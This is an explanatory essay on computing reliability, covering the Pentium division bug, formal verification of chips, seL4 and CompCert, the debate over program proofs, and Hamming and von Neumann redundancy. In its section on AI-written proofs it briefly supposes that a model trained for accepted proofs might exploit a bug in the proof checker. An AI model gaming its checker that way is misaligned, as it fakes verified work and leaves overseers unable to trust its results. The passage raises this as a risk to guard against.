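Adding two long binary numbers is slow because a carry may have to pass through every bit. The Pentium's divider saves time by storing the carries separately, so it holds p as two numbers not yet fully added. To look up a digit, it adds only the leading bits of each. The result can miss a carry from the lower bits, in which case the divider selects the cell just below the correct one, corresponding to a value of p 1/8 lower.

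Designers have to allow for this by lowering some of the boundaries between digits in the table. Shirriff worked out the table's contents by examining the transistors of a faulty chip under a microscope, and he concluded that Intel had also mistakenly lowered the upper boundary of the region for the digit 2. As a result, 16 cells that should have contained 2 contained 0, the value Intel gave unused cells.

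One column of the table covers divisors from 1.4375 to 1.5. In that column p can come very close to 4, because 8/3 × 1.5 = 4, but lowering the boundary by 1/8 made the 2s stop at 3.875. Suppose p = 3.9 and d = 1.49. With the correct digit, 2, the chip subtracts 2.98 and multiplies the remaining 0.92 by 4. The new p, 3.68, is within the limit of 3.97. With the table's incorrect digit, 0, the chip subtracts nothing, and the new p is 15.6. The later digits cannot make up for this, so the quotient comes out too small.

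If divisions reached all 16 cells easily, Shirriff would expect perhaps one in a thousand to go wrong. But where two digits are acceptable, Intel's table happens to contain the higher one, which subtracts more from p and keeps it away from the upper boundary. This makes 11 of the cells unreachable. A division can reach the other five only if missed carries lead to the lower digit at several steps in a row. That requires a divisor with ones in the fifth to tenth places after the binary point, a condition for which Edelman (1997) gave a new proof. Coe's divisor, 3,145,727, is one less than 3 × 2^20, so in binary it is 10 followed by twenty ones. The division must also pass through nine specific steps, and by then the chip has produced several correct digits, so the first wrong digit is usually the ninth or tenth decimal digit.

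Intel instead said that a script for copying the table into the circuit had left out a few entries. Shirriff doubts this because the edge of the table follows the wrongly lowered boundary exactly, which a copying accident would be unlikely to produce. Robert Colwell, the architect of a later Intel processor, wrote that engineers relying on a faulty proof had shrunk a table inherited from the 486, and that the testers had trusted them. Shirriff points out that the 486 had no such table, which casts doubt on Colwell's account and on its use as a warning about proofs.

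### How often users would encounter it

Intel estimated one error in about 9 billion divisions by assuming all bit patterns are equally likely. It also assumed a spreadsheet user does 1,000 divisions a day, and concluded that such a user would encounter an error once in 27,000 years. (Its figures give about 25,000.) IBM Research (1994) estimated one error every 24 days.

IBM argued that the numbers in spreadsheets are not random bit patterns. For example, a computer that calculates 4.1 − 1.1 gets a result slightly below 3, because neither number has an exact binary form. A number just below 3 has the long run of ones that the fault requires. In IBM's experiments with short decimal numbers such as prices, between one in 250 and one in 3,000 results were risky divisors. IBM took one in 1,000 as typical and estimated that one dividend in 100,000 would trigger the fault with such a divisor, for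 a rate of one error in 100 million divisions. It also assumed that a spreadsheet does about 4,700 divisions a second for 15 minutes a day, or 4.2 million a day.

Intel and IBM disagreed about the operational profile. Their estimates of how often a user would encounter the error differ by a factor of about 400,000. IBM's assumptions about bit patterns account for a factor of only 90, and most of the rest comes from the companies' different assumptions about the number of divisions a day.

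In IBM's example, a Pentium calculates a contractor's yearly income as $43,690.53 instead of $43,690.67. Shirriff calls IBM's choice of numbers contrived and notes that IBM had a competing processor. Nicely also thought Intel was closer to the truth than IBM. As far as Shirriff could establish, nobody but Nicely noticed the fault in real work, but this is only weak evidence that errors were rare, because most people had no reason to check.

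### Testing before and after manufacture

A double-precision number, the usual format for scientific work, stores 52 bits of its significand, the part that contains its digits, so there are 2^104, or about 2 × 10^31, pairs of significands to divide. If a division takes about 40 clock cycles, a 60 MHz Pentium can do about 1.5 million a second and would need about 4 × 10^17 years to try every pair.

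Finding this fault would have taken far less time than exhaustive testing. The same chip can do 9 billion random divisions in 100 minutes, and in five hours it would have a 95 per cent chance of making at least one error. These times exclude generating the numbers and checking the answers.

Before manufacture, though, engineers have only a simulation of the chip, which is extremely slow. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) reports that a simulation of the whole Core i7 ran at two or three clock cycles a second, while the real chip ran at 2.66 billion. All the simulations on a large server farm added up to a few minutes of running time on one processor. A single simulator running at two or three cycles a second would take more than 4,000 years to do 9 billion divisions. The Core i7 is far more complex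 than the Pentium, and simulating only the divider is much quicker, but the gap is large enough to explain why simulation can miss rare errors.

Intel did test one part of the divider, the lookup table, exhaustively. According to Shirriff, each Pentium contained a circuit that went through the table's inputs and compared a checksum of the outputs with the expected value. This test could detect manufacturing defects but not the division bug, because the expected value came from the same wrong table.

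Intel could not correct the chips once they were on sale, because the table was made of transistors and the microcode, the built-in instructions that control the chip's circuits, was in permanent memory. With the Pentium Pro in 1995, Intel added a small memory for up to 60 replacement microinstructions, which the computer loads when it starts. Such a patch cannot change a faulty circuit, but it can sometimes make the processor avoid using it. Intel fixed the divider in a new version of the chip by putting a 2 in every unused table cell, which removed the faulty boundary and made the table's circuit about a third smaller.

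### Proving a divider correct

With the invariant, a checker can verify the whole table without trying every division. For each cell, it must show that the digit leaves a remainder between −2d/3 and 2d/3 for every p and d that can lead the chip to that cell. These limits are straight lines, so if the digit is acceptable at the corners of the region of possible p and d, it is acceptable everywhere inside. A computer can check all 2,048 cells in a moment, and the result covers all 2^104 pairs. The check would have found the 0 in the cell from 3.875 to 4, where only a 2 is acceptable. Randal Bryant and other computer scientists published machine-checked proofs about SRT dividers in the years after the Pentium affair.

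AMD's K5 processor used a different method of division, which Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann (1998) proved correct in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the AMD5K86 Floating-Point Division Program*. To divide by d, the K5 looks up an approximation s to 1/d in a 128-entry table, then twice replaces s with s(2 − sd). If s = (1 − e)/d, the new value is (1 − e²)/d, so each replacement squares the relative error. The error starts below 3/512 and ends below 2^-28, even with rounding. The chip uses the final s to calculate the quotient in four pieces, subtracting the corresponding multiple of d from the remainder after each of the first three.

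The K5 division also has an invariant, which is that the dividend divided by d always equals the sum of the quotient pieces so far, plus the remainder divided by d. Moore and colleagues had to show that each remainder fits exactly into 64 bits, because any rounding there would break the equality. They also showed that each piece is so much smaller than the one before that adding them up does not spoil the final rounding. They proved that for every dividend and every nonzero divisor in the chip's most precise format, the division program returns the exact quotient, correctly rounded. A program called ACL2 checked the proof.

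The proof relies on ACL2 itself and on the chip's adder, multiplier and rounder, which Moore and colleagues assumed to work as described. They warn that a bug could also remain if their description of the hardware was wrong or if the theorem left out an important property. The theorem left out infinities, signed zeros and the codes for invalid results, which AMD tested exhaustively instead.

The proof revealed no error in the division program, but a similar proof for square roots led AMD to change the chip's microcode, as Russinoff reports in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance*. He later verified an AMD integer divider that uses the SRT method, in *A Mechanically Verified Commercial SRT Divider*. That proof extended to the register-transfer design, a detailed description of the circuit's logic, so it required fewer assumptions about the hardware.

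### Replacing tests at Intel

Intel began using proof to verify its floating-point circuits with the Pentium Pro, but for years it used proof only to supplement full testing. For the Core i7, Kaivola and colleagues made proof the main method for the execution cluster, the part of each core that does the calculations. The cluster carries out more than 2,700 different microinstructions, and a microinstruction that takes two 80-bit numbers has 2^160 possible inputs. The team kept some early tests but dropped the large random test runs that engineers normally use to cover as many situations as possible.

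The team relied on symbolic simulation. An ordinary simulation sets each input bit to 0 or 1, whereas a symbolic one uses a variable, so each wire carries a formula. If the inputs to a one-bit adder are a and b, the formula for the sum is "exactly one of a and b is 1", so one run covers all four cases. For larger circuits the formulas can become too big to handle, so the team divided multiplication and division into smaller steps and verified those.

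The work took about 20 person-years, with five to eight people on it at any time, roughly the size of a normal testing team. Kaivola and colleagues do not say how many bugs they found before manufacture, but they describe the ones they missed. Three of these reached the first manufactured chips, and Intel fixed them before the design was ready for production. Tests of the whole simulated chip caught two more.

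In three of the five cases, the specification was wrong. In one of these three, the circuit and its specification both reused material from an earlier project, and neither included an intended change. In the remaining two of the five, the team had not yet verified the relevant logic.

Three was the lowest number for any of the chip's main parts. This result shows that verification could replace most of the tests at a similar cost. It does not prove that verification works better than testing, because the parts differ and this team could reuse proofs from earlier chips.

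Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), in *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation*, describe such verification as standard in virtually all Intel Core projects of the previous two decades. They also used symbolic simulation to look for possible data leaks from one computation to another, and in their presentation they report previously unknown potential leaks in the execution cluster. A proof that a circuit gives the right results does not rule out leaks unless the specification covers them.

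### How many chips work the first time

Most chip projects still need more than one attempt. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5 per cent of the 320 respondents working on custom chips reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version needed no redesign before production. The figure for 2024 was 14.4 per cent, which Wilson Research Group's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) called the lowest in two decades. The organisers changed how they recruited participants in 2024, so their summary of the findings treats that year as the most reliable comparison.

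A failed first version usually causes delay and expense rather than putting a faulty product in customers' hands. Intel's schedule, for example, allowed 9 to 12 months between the first design sent to the factory and one ready for production. The survey does not establish why the success rate fell, or how much of each design engineers had formally verified. Logic errors remain a major reason for redesign, but respondents also reported problems with firmware, power, clocks, timing and security. Many of these problems arise from interactions between parts of a system, which a proof about a single part, such as a divider, does not cover.

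## seL4 and CompCert: what a proved program guarantees

A page of mathematics can specify a divider, which does only one job. An operating-system kernel does dozens of jobs that share the same data, and it has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. On 29 July 2009, according to the seL4 project, a team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that its kernel, seL4, meets its specification. Around the same time, the French computer scientist Xavier Leroy was proving the correctness of CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into processor instructions). Both are now in practical use, and years of testing have shown where such proofs hold and where faults still occur.

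### How a refinement proof works

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) starts with an abstract specification, which describes what each kernel operation does but not how. For example, the specification lets the scheduler, which decides which program runs next, choose any program that is ready to run, while the C code follows a particular rule. The code is a refinement of the specification if, in this and every other operation, it does only what the specification allows.

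To prove this, the team defined a relation between the states of the two levels. For instance, a linked list in the kernel's memory might correspond to a set of waiting programs in the specification. For each operation, the team had to prove that if the two levels start in corresponding states, then for any state the C code can move to, the specification allows a move to a corresponding state. Since the initial states correspond, the states still correspond after any number of operations. The proof therefore covers every sequence of operations without checking each one separately.

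Klein and colleagues added an executable specification between the two levels. It contains the kernel's data structures and algorithms, and a tool generated it from a prototype written in Haskell. They proved that this middle specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the middle specification, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. In their model, user programs can change the memory they have access to in any way, so the result holds even if a program attacks the kernel.

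Most of the work went into invariants, and the team proved more than 150 of them. One simple kind concerns lists in which each entry points to the next and the next points back. Every operation that changes such a list must leave the pointers consistent, and the proof must show that no other operation damages them. Adding an entry breaks the invariant for a moment, which would be dangerous if something interrupted the kernel halfway. The designers therefore kept interrupts mostly off while the kernel runs and limited the proof to a single processor.

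### What the proof cost and what it found

The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, which controls the processor directly. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the proof covered 7,500 of the C lines and was 200,000 lines long, about 27 lines for each line of verified code. The proof took about 20 person-years, including nine spent on tools and general research. Designing and programming the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues estimated that they could prove a second kernel in six person-years.

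Before the proof of the C code began in earnest, testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in it. The proof found another 144. Most were typing errors, misread specifications, or places a programmer had forgotten to update. In one case, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF to mean that no interrupt was waiting, but one line of code checked for zero. Many of these simple mistakes could crash the kernel or open a security hole. The earlier proof about the executable specification had exposed deeper mistakes, such as missing checks on user input.

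A change to the program requires a change to the proof, and the size of the code change is a poor guide to the size of the proof change. One new system call took a day to design and program and less than a week to verify. Another feature affected under 5 per cent of the code but broke invariants that much of the kernel relied on, and re-verification took about one person-year. Littlewood's rule for statistical testing requires discarding all earlier evidence after a repair, whereas the parts of a proof that a change leaves intact can be reused.

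### A compiler that preserves meaning

The seL4 proof originally stopped at the C code, so it assumed that the compiler would translate that code correctly. CompCert addresses this problem. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* defines a program's behaviour as everything the outside world can observe, namely its inputs, its outputs and whether it ever stops. The theorem is that if CompCert translates a source program into machine code, and the source program runs without an invalid operation, then the machine code behaves exactly as the source program does.

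The theorem guarantees nothing about the result if the source program reads past the end of an array. It also allows CompCert to refuse to translate a program. Leroy notes that a compiler that refused every program would satisfy the theorem too, so ordinary testing is needed to determine whether the compiler is useful.

CompCert translates a program in 14 passes, and the proof shows that each preserves the program's behaviour. Leroy reports that the development has 42,000 lines, about three quarters of them proof, and took about three person-years. In a small set of benchmarks, the compiled programs ran 12 per cent slower than those from GCC, a standard compiler, at its second optimisation level.

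Leroy left the part of CompCert that assigns registers unproved and instead proved a small program that checks its output. A processor has only a few registers, the fast storage slots that hold the numbers it is working on, while a program may have hundreds of temporary values. Two values can share a register only if the program never needs both at once. The compiler draws a graph that links each pair of values that cannot share, then gives every value a colour, standing for a register or a slot in memory, so that linked values have different colours. Finding a good colouring takes a complicated program that would be hard to prove correct, but checking one is easy because the checker only compares the colours at the two ends of each link. If the unproved program makes a mistake, compilation stops, and the user gets an error message instead of faulty machine code.

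By Rice's theorem, no checker can always tell whether two arbitrary programs behave alike, but this checker needs to judge only one kind of change.

### The trusted base

Everything that a proof assumes to be correct without checking it makes up the trusted base. *QED at Large* (2020) traces the concept to a 1981 paper on computer security by John Rushby, who also explained why bridges are easier to test than software. Each of the two proofs has a trusted base of several parts:

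| | seL4 | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The abstract description of the kernel | The formal definitions of C and of the processor's instructions |
| Code without a proof | About 340 lines of assembly (on ARM processors) and 1,200 lines that start the kernel | The assembler, the linker and, in Leroy's first version, the parser |
| Hardware | Works as the model predicts; no other device overwrites the kernel's memory | Carries out instructions as defined |
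| Proof tools | The logic and the checker of the program Isabelle | The checker of the program Coq, and the tools that turn Coq code into a running compiler |

The seL4 entries come from seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, which also states that the confidentiality proof does not cover timing. A program might still extract a secret by measuring how long an operation takes.

Researchers can shrink a trusted base by proving more of it. On some processors, seL4's guarantee no longer depends on the compiler being correct, because an automatic tool checks that the machine code matches the C code. *Granite* (2026) proves a processor design correct, which removes the design from the trusted base but leaves in it about 700 lines specifying what the processor should do and what information it may leak. Some assumptions will always remain, because no proof about a program can rule out a broken chip or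 a particle that flips a bit in memory.

Isabelle and Coq both limit how much code their proofs depend on. A person or a search program can construct a proof by any method, because a small checker then verifies every step. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, cite a finding that Coq has still had an average of one critical bug a year. One of these bugs let users prove a false statement by defining a type with more than 255 alternatives. Monniaux and Boulmé consider it highly unlikely that an honest programmer would accidentally trigger such a bug in exactly the way needed to get a faulty compiler past the checker, the tests and human reviewers.

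Leroy also worries least about the checker. He thinks the most delicate question is perhaps whether the formal definition of C matches the C that programmers use. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say their proof only shows that the kernel has the same bugs as its specification. But they point out that the specification is a third of the size of the code and much easier to reason about.

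### Attempts to break CompCert

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues describe Csmith, a program they built to write random C programs. They translated each random program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's version gave a different answer from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong, so the comparison served as a test oracle. This works only if each program has a single correct meaning, so most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding the 191 kinds of operation that the C standard lists as leaving a program with no defined meaning.

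In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used compiler. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, had at some point produced wrong machine code without a warning.

Six of CompCert's bugs were in the front end, which had no proof at the time. One affected a test of whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. The answer should always be yes, but CompCert treated the numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into a very large positive number. Two more bugs came from a gap in the specification. When a function needed a lot of memory, CompCert generated an instruction containing the number −44,432, which does not fit in the 16 bits available for it. The formal definition of the processor's instructions omitted this limit, so the proof could not catch the mistake, but the assembler,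 which has no proof, rejected the instruction.

Leroy responded partly by extending the proof to more of the front end. Yang and colleagues then tested the version under development for about six years of processor time. They found no wrong machine code and none of the bugs in optimising passes that they had found in every other compiler. Csmith's random programs did not use fractions, text strings or recursion, so this result provides little evidence about how CompCert handles those. It is still strong evidence for the proof, because the other compilers had no such proof.

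Users who know what the proof covers can avoid relying on features outside it. According to *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026), a control system for nuclear plants uses CompCert and strictly avoids the extensions that the proof does not cover.

### Faults at the edges

The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years, nobody has found a case in which the verified code departs from its specification. A developer's statement about its own product deserves some caution, but the project also reports defects in kernel versions without a proof, such as the one for several processors, and small defects in every kind of code that the proof assumes is correct, including the start-up code. The same project develops and tests this unverified code, so it serves as a rough control group. The difference suggests that the proof, more than careful programming,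 explains the clean record of the verified code.

The project still runs hundreds of tests for every change. Some exercise verified code, where they can only reveal that the specification differs from what its developers intended.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, went looking for faults in three other proved systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and have to stay consistent even when messages go missing or machines crash. The rules for doing this are notoriously hard to get right. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the search and found no mistake in how the three systems implemented these rules, but they did find 16 bugs:

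| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved program to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi assumed that a request always arrives in one piece, and crashed when only part of one had arrived |
| Verification tools | 3 | An operating-system signal could make IronFleet's tools accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not rule out carrying out the same request twice |

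In Chapar, a network message that arrived twice could replace new data with old. The fault came from combining two choices that were each reasonable alone. The proof assumed a reliable network, and the connecting code sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them.

The three systems were research prototypes, so bugs in their connecting code are unsurprising. All 16 bugs occurred in code that typically came to a few hundred lines per system, a tiny part of a trusted base that includes a whole operating system, so testers can concentrate on those lines. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tools that does this and detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

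### The dispute over program proofs

In 1979, when proofs on this scale were still out of reach, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that such proofs would never earn much trust. Mathematicians believe a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to each other, simplified it and used the result in their own work, which tends to expose mistakes. A proof about a program is long, dull and specific to that program, so nobody will read it for pleasure or build on it. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also doubted that an automatic verifier printing "VERIFIED" would give anyone a good reason to rely on the program.

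They were right that people wouldn't read such proofs. Printed out, seL4's proof would be a stack of paper about half a metre high. But a proof checker applies the same rules to the last page as to the first. Leroy cites the mathematician Thomas Hales, who argued that proofs checked this way are orders of magnitude more trustworthy than proofs carefully checked by hand. The checker itself gets the social scrutiny that individual proofs lack, because thousands of people use it for unrelated work and report its bugs. CompCert's results also count against the 1979 prediction, and Lipton's own blog quoted them in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019).

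Only the part of the criticism about the specification still holds. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis observed that people start with an informal idea of what they want, and no proof can connect that idea to a formal text. For this step, Leroy himself recommends expert review and testing, the kind of social process they had in mind. The philosopher James Fetzer raised a related objection in 1988, arguing that a proof can be about a mathematical model of a computer but never about the physical machine.

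### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, the main obstacle to proving more software correct was the labour, but language models are now removing much of it. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc, Theodore Ehrenborg and colleagues tested models on vericoding, which they define as writing both a program and a proof that the program meets a given formal specification. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages. Models available at the time succeeded on 82 per cent of those in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. Part of the difference is probably due to Dafny passing many of the proof steps to an automatic solver, while Lean usually requires more of them to be explicit. Most of the tasks are far smaller than a kernel.

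Language models can make mistakes as long as a checker verifies their proofs. If a model produces a hundred wrong proofs and one correct one, the checker will reject the wrong ones and accept the correct one. CompCert can use an unproved program to colour its graph for the same reason. The new risk is that a model trained to get proofs accepted might exploit a bug in the checker, since a false proof that passed would earn the same reward as a real one. Monniaux and Boulmé are relaxed about bugs in Coq because they assume that nobody is trying to exploit them. A second, independently written checker would reduce this risk.

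By 2026, AI agents were writing proved programs that people might use. In one project, they rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. The programmer Kiran Gopinathan then had the result fuzzed, which found two faults. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs, and could make the program write outside its memory. The other was in the code that reads archive files, which nobody had proved correct. Both faults were again outside the proved compression code.

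The zlib theorem also shows how little a correct proof may establish. A program that left every file unchanged when asked to compress or decompress it would satisfy the theorem. To rule that out, someone has to notice the omission and add a requirement, for example that other programs can read the compressed files.

seL4's abstract specification took about four person-months to write, and the proof took 20 person-years. AI can greatly reduce the work of proving, and it can draft specifications too. But a checker only compares a program with the specification it is given, and no similar tool compares a specification with what people want. Wrong specifications caused most of the bugs that Intel's proofs missed in the Core i7. If proofs come to take almost no work, wrong specifications are likely to cause most of the bugs that remain in other proved systems.

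### Proposals to prove AI systems safe

*Provably Safe Systems* (Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, 2023) proposes applying the same method to AI, by running powerful AI systems only with a proof that they meet a safety specification. The AI could write the proof. People would need to trust only the proof checker, and even an AI far more intelligent than people cannot prove a false theorem.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a paper led by David Dalrymple and Joar Skalse to which Tegmark and Omohundro also contributed, divides the task into three parts. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than a certainty. The seL4 proof's equivalent of a world model is a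 description of one processor and its memory, and even that leaves out the timing of operations.

Andrew Dickson objects to this in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), with an argument that resembles Fetzer's. People want guarantees about the physical world, for instance that a system will not help cause a pandemic, but a proof is about symbols. Proving such a guarantee would require a model of biology and human behaviour far more precise than any that exists, along with accurate data about the current state of the world. Dickson doubts that AI will supply these soon, because measuring and modelling the world is harder than writing proofs. He adds that a proof attached to an AI system does not show that the physical machine matches its description, so somebody would have to keep inspecting the machine.

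Nora Ammann, who contributed to the 2024 proposal, answered such criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Defenders of the approach point out that engineers already use imperfect models to build bridges and aircraft, and allow for the errors with safety margins. They also say that a guarantee for a limited task needs only a model of what matters to that task. For example, an AI that controls a power grid could have a specification about voltages and loads, which engineers know how to model.

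This answer is convincing for the power grid but much less so for a general-purpose assistant that talks to millions of people. Nobody has a formal definition of a harmful conversation, and a safety margin helps little when the model leaves out how the harm occurs. Fonseca and colleagues examined systems whose designers understood networks well, and even there the simple assumption that the network was reliable was wrong.

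Proof is better suited to the ordinary software around an AI system than to the AI itself. A kernel such as seL4 can confine a program to the memory and devices that its owner has authorised, and the proof does not depend on how clever or hostile the program is. But if the owner authorises the program to send messages to people, the kernel will deliver them correctly even if their content is harmful.

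## Von Neumann and Hamming: reliable computation from unreliable parts

A proof about a program cannot prevent physical faults in the hardware that runs it. Engineers deal with those faults through redundancy, meaning extra components, information or computation for detecting or outvoting errors. Richard Hamming and John von Neumann worked out much of the basic theory around 1950, when computers were made of unreliable relays and vacuum tubes. Hamming showed how to correct wrong bits in data, and von Neumann showed how to compute reliably even if every component, including those that correct errors, sometimes gives a wrong result.

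### Locating a wrong bit

*Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (Hamming, 1950) describes two relay computers that Hamming's employer, Bell Telephone Laboratories, built for the Aberdeen Proving Grounds. They had 8,900 relays, and two or three relays failed each day, about one failure in every two to three million operations. The computers could detect these errors but not correct them, so calculations often stopped when nobody was there to restart them. According to MacTutor, a website on the history of mathematics, Hamming came back one Monday in 1947 to find that an early error had ruined a weekend's calculation. He reasoned that if the computer could detect an error, there must be a way to locate it.

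The simplest way to detect an error is to add a parity bit, chosen so that the total number of 1s is even. If one bit flips, the total becomes odd, but this does not show which bit flipped. Hamming used several parity bits, each covering a different set of positions, so that the pattern of failed checks gives the position of the wrong bit. His seven-bit code stores four bits of data in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and parity bits in positions 1, 2 and 4:

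| Parity bit in position | Positions that must contain an even number of 1s |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

Each set contains the positions that have a 1 in a particular place when written in binary. For example, the set for the fours place is 4, 5, 6 and 7, which are 100, 101, 110 and 111 in binary.

To encode the data 1100, we put 1, 1, 0 and 0 in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Positions 3, 5 and 7 then contain two 1s, so the parity bit in position 1 must be 0. Positions 3, 6 and 7 contain one 1, so position 2 must be 1. Positions 5, 6 and 7 also contain one 1, so position 4 must be 1. The complete codeword is 0111100.

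Now suppose the bit in position 5 flips, which gives 0111000. We write 1 for each check that fails and 0 for each that passes:

- Positions 4, 5, 6 and 7 contain one 1, so the check fails: 1.
- Positions 2, 3, 6 and 7 contain two 1s, so the check passes: 0.
- Positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 contain one 1, so the check fails: 1.

Together these digits make 101, the binary for 5. Flipping position 5 back restores the codeword. The method also works if a parity bit is wrong. If position 4 flips, only its own check fails, which gives 100, the binary for 4. Three checks have eight possible outcomes, one for each of the seven positions and one for no error.

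### Error correction in server memory

This code fails when two bits are wrong. If positions 5 and 6 both flip, the checks give 011, or 3, so the decoder flips position 3 and leaves three wrong bits instead of two. Hamming added an eighth bit that makes the number of 1s in the whole word even. One flip makes that number odd. Two flips leave it even, but some of the other checks fail, which shows that two bits are wrong. The decoder cannot locate them, but it can report the error instead of making a bad repair. Three flips also make the number odd, so the decoder can still treat them as a single flip.

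Servers commonly use a longer code of this kind for each 64-bit word of memory. Seven parity bits are enough to locate any single error, and an eighth detects double errors, so each word takes up 72 bits. If each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong when the processor reads it, an unprotected 64-bit word is wrong about 64 times in a million. With the code, correction fails only if at least two of the 72 bits are wrong. There are 2,556 possible pairs, so the chance of this is about 2.6 in a billion, which is lower by a factor of about 25,000.

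This calculation assumes that errors are independent and do not accumulate. Many servers therefore read through their memory regularly and repair single errors before a second one occurs in the same word. Designers can also spread the bits of each word over several chips, so that one broken chip does not damage many bits of the same word.

### Why computation is harder to protect

A memory controller can check a stored word without interpreting it, because the word's correct value does not change while it sits in memory. A computation changes the data, so the parity bits have to change to match. Suppose a circuit combines two numbers with AND, which gives a 1 only where both numbers have a 1. For 5 (0101) and 6 (0110), the correct result is 4 (0100). In Hamming's code, 5 is 0100101 and 6 is 1100110. If the circuit applies AND to these codewords position by position, it gets 0100100, which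 is not a codeword. The decoder then flips position 7 and gets 0100101, the codeword for 5, so the final answer is wrong even though every gate worked.

Some operations preserve the code that protects their data, as matrix arithmetic can with checksums, but a general-purpose circuit needs another method. Errors also spread during a computation, because later steps use the wrong result. Hamming contrasted computers with telephone exchanges, where calls take many largely independent paths and an error affects only a few calls. A computer uses the same equipment repeatedly, so one undetected error can corrupt all the results that follow.

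Triple modular redundancy avoids the coding problem by running three copies of the circuit and letting a voter take the majority. Suppose each copy independently gives the wrong one-bit answer with probability p. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are wrong, which has probability p³. The total is

3p² − 2p³.

| One copy wrong | Majority of three wrong |
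|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 |

If three components each give a wrong answer independently with probability p, taking a majority vote changes the probability of a wrong answer from p to 3p² − 2p³. The reduction is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is positive when p is below one half and negative when p is above it, so voting makes errors more likely if the components are wrong more than half the time.

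The probability p that a component has failed can exceed one half even for good components, if they break permanently and nobody replaces them. Suppose each copy breaks at a constant rate and lasts 10,000 hours on average. Over ten hours, p is about 0.001, and voting among three copies reduces the chance of system failure to about three in a million. But after about 6,900 hours, p exceeds one half. Three copies with a perfect voter last only about 8,300 hours on average, less than a single copy, because the system fails when the second copy breaks. Voting therefore suits short tasks with repairs in between, such as flights.

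The voter can also make mistakes. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, calculated that if the voter errs with probability ε, the final answer is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³).

The system's error rate can never be less than ε, the error rate of the voter. If ε and p, the error rate of each copy, are both 0.001, the system's error rate is 0.001003, slightly worse than that of one copy with no voter. Adding another voter would not remove this limit, because the component that produces the final answer would still have its own error rate.

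### Bundles of wires

Von Neumann presented this work in lectures in 1952 and published it in 1956. He assumed that every gate gives the wrong output with probability ε each time it operates, independently of everything else. Without correction, even a small ε eventually makes the result unreliable. A bit that circulates through a gate with ε = 0.5 per cent has a 68 per cent chance of being right after 100 cycles, and barely more than a 50 per cent chance after 500.

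Repeated voting can stop this decay. If the three inputs to each vote are independent and should agree, von Neumann's formula shows that the error rate settles at a level below chance as long as ε is below 1/6. When ε is 8 per cent, that level is about 10 per cent. If ε is 1/6 or more, the answers drift towards pure chance.

But in a circuit, the three inputs are independent only if each comes from its own copy of everything before it. Each further step therefore triples the number of gates. Von Neumann calculated that a computation 160 steps deep would multiply the number of gates by about 2 × 10^76, somewhat more than the supposed number of electrons in the universe.

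Von Neumann's practical alternative was to replace each wire with a bundle of N wires that should all carry the same bit. The bundle counts as 1 if at least 93 per cent of the wires carry a 1, and as 0 if at most 7 per cent do. Anything in between is a malfunction. This removes the limit set by the last gate, because no single gate decides the value of a bundle. The limit returns only if one unreliable component has to convert the final bundle back into a single bit.

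Each operation on bundles has two stages, which are easiest to follow with majority gates. In the executive stage, N gates each take one wire from each of three bundles. Suppose two bundles carry 1, the third carries 0, and 7 per cent of the wires in each are wrong. The output should be 1, but a gate can output 0 if its wire from either of the first two bundles is wrong. Up to 14 per cent of the output wires may therefore be wrong, and after a few more operations the bundle's value would be lost.

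The restoring stage brings the error back down by splitting every wire into three, shuffling the wires, and feeding them in groups of three into N more majority gates. If a fraction α of the wires was wrong, the new fraction is about 3α² − 2α³, the same formula as for three voted copies. An error of 14 per cent falls to about 5 per cent, which is back within the limit. The shuffling matters because the three branches of a split wire always carry the same value, so a vote among them would correct nothing.

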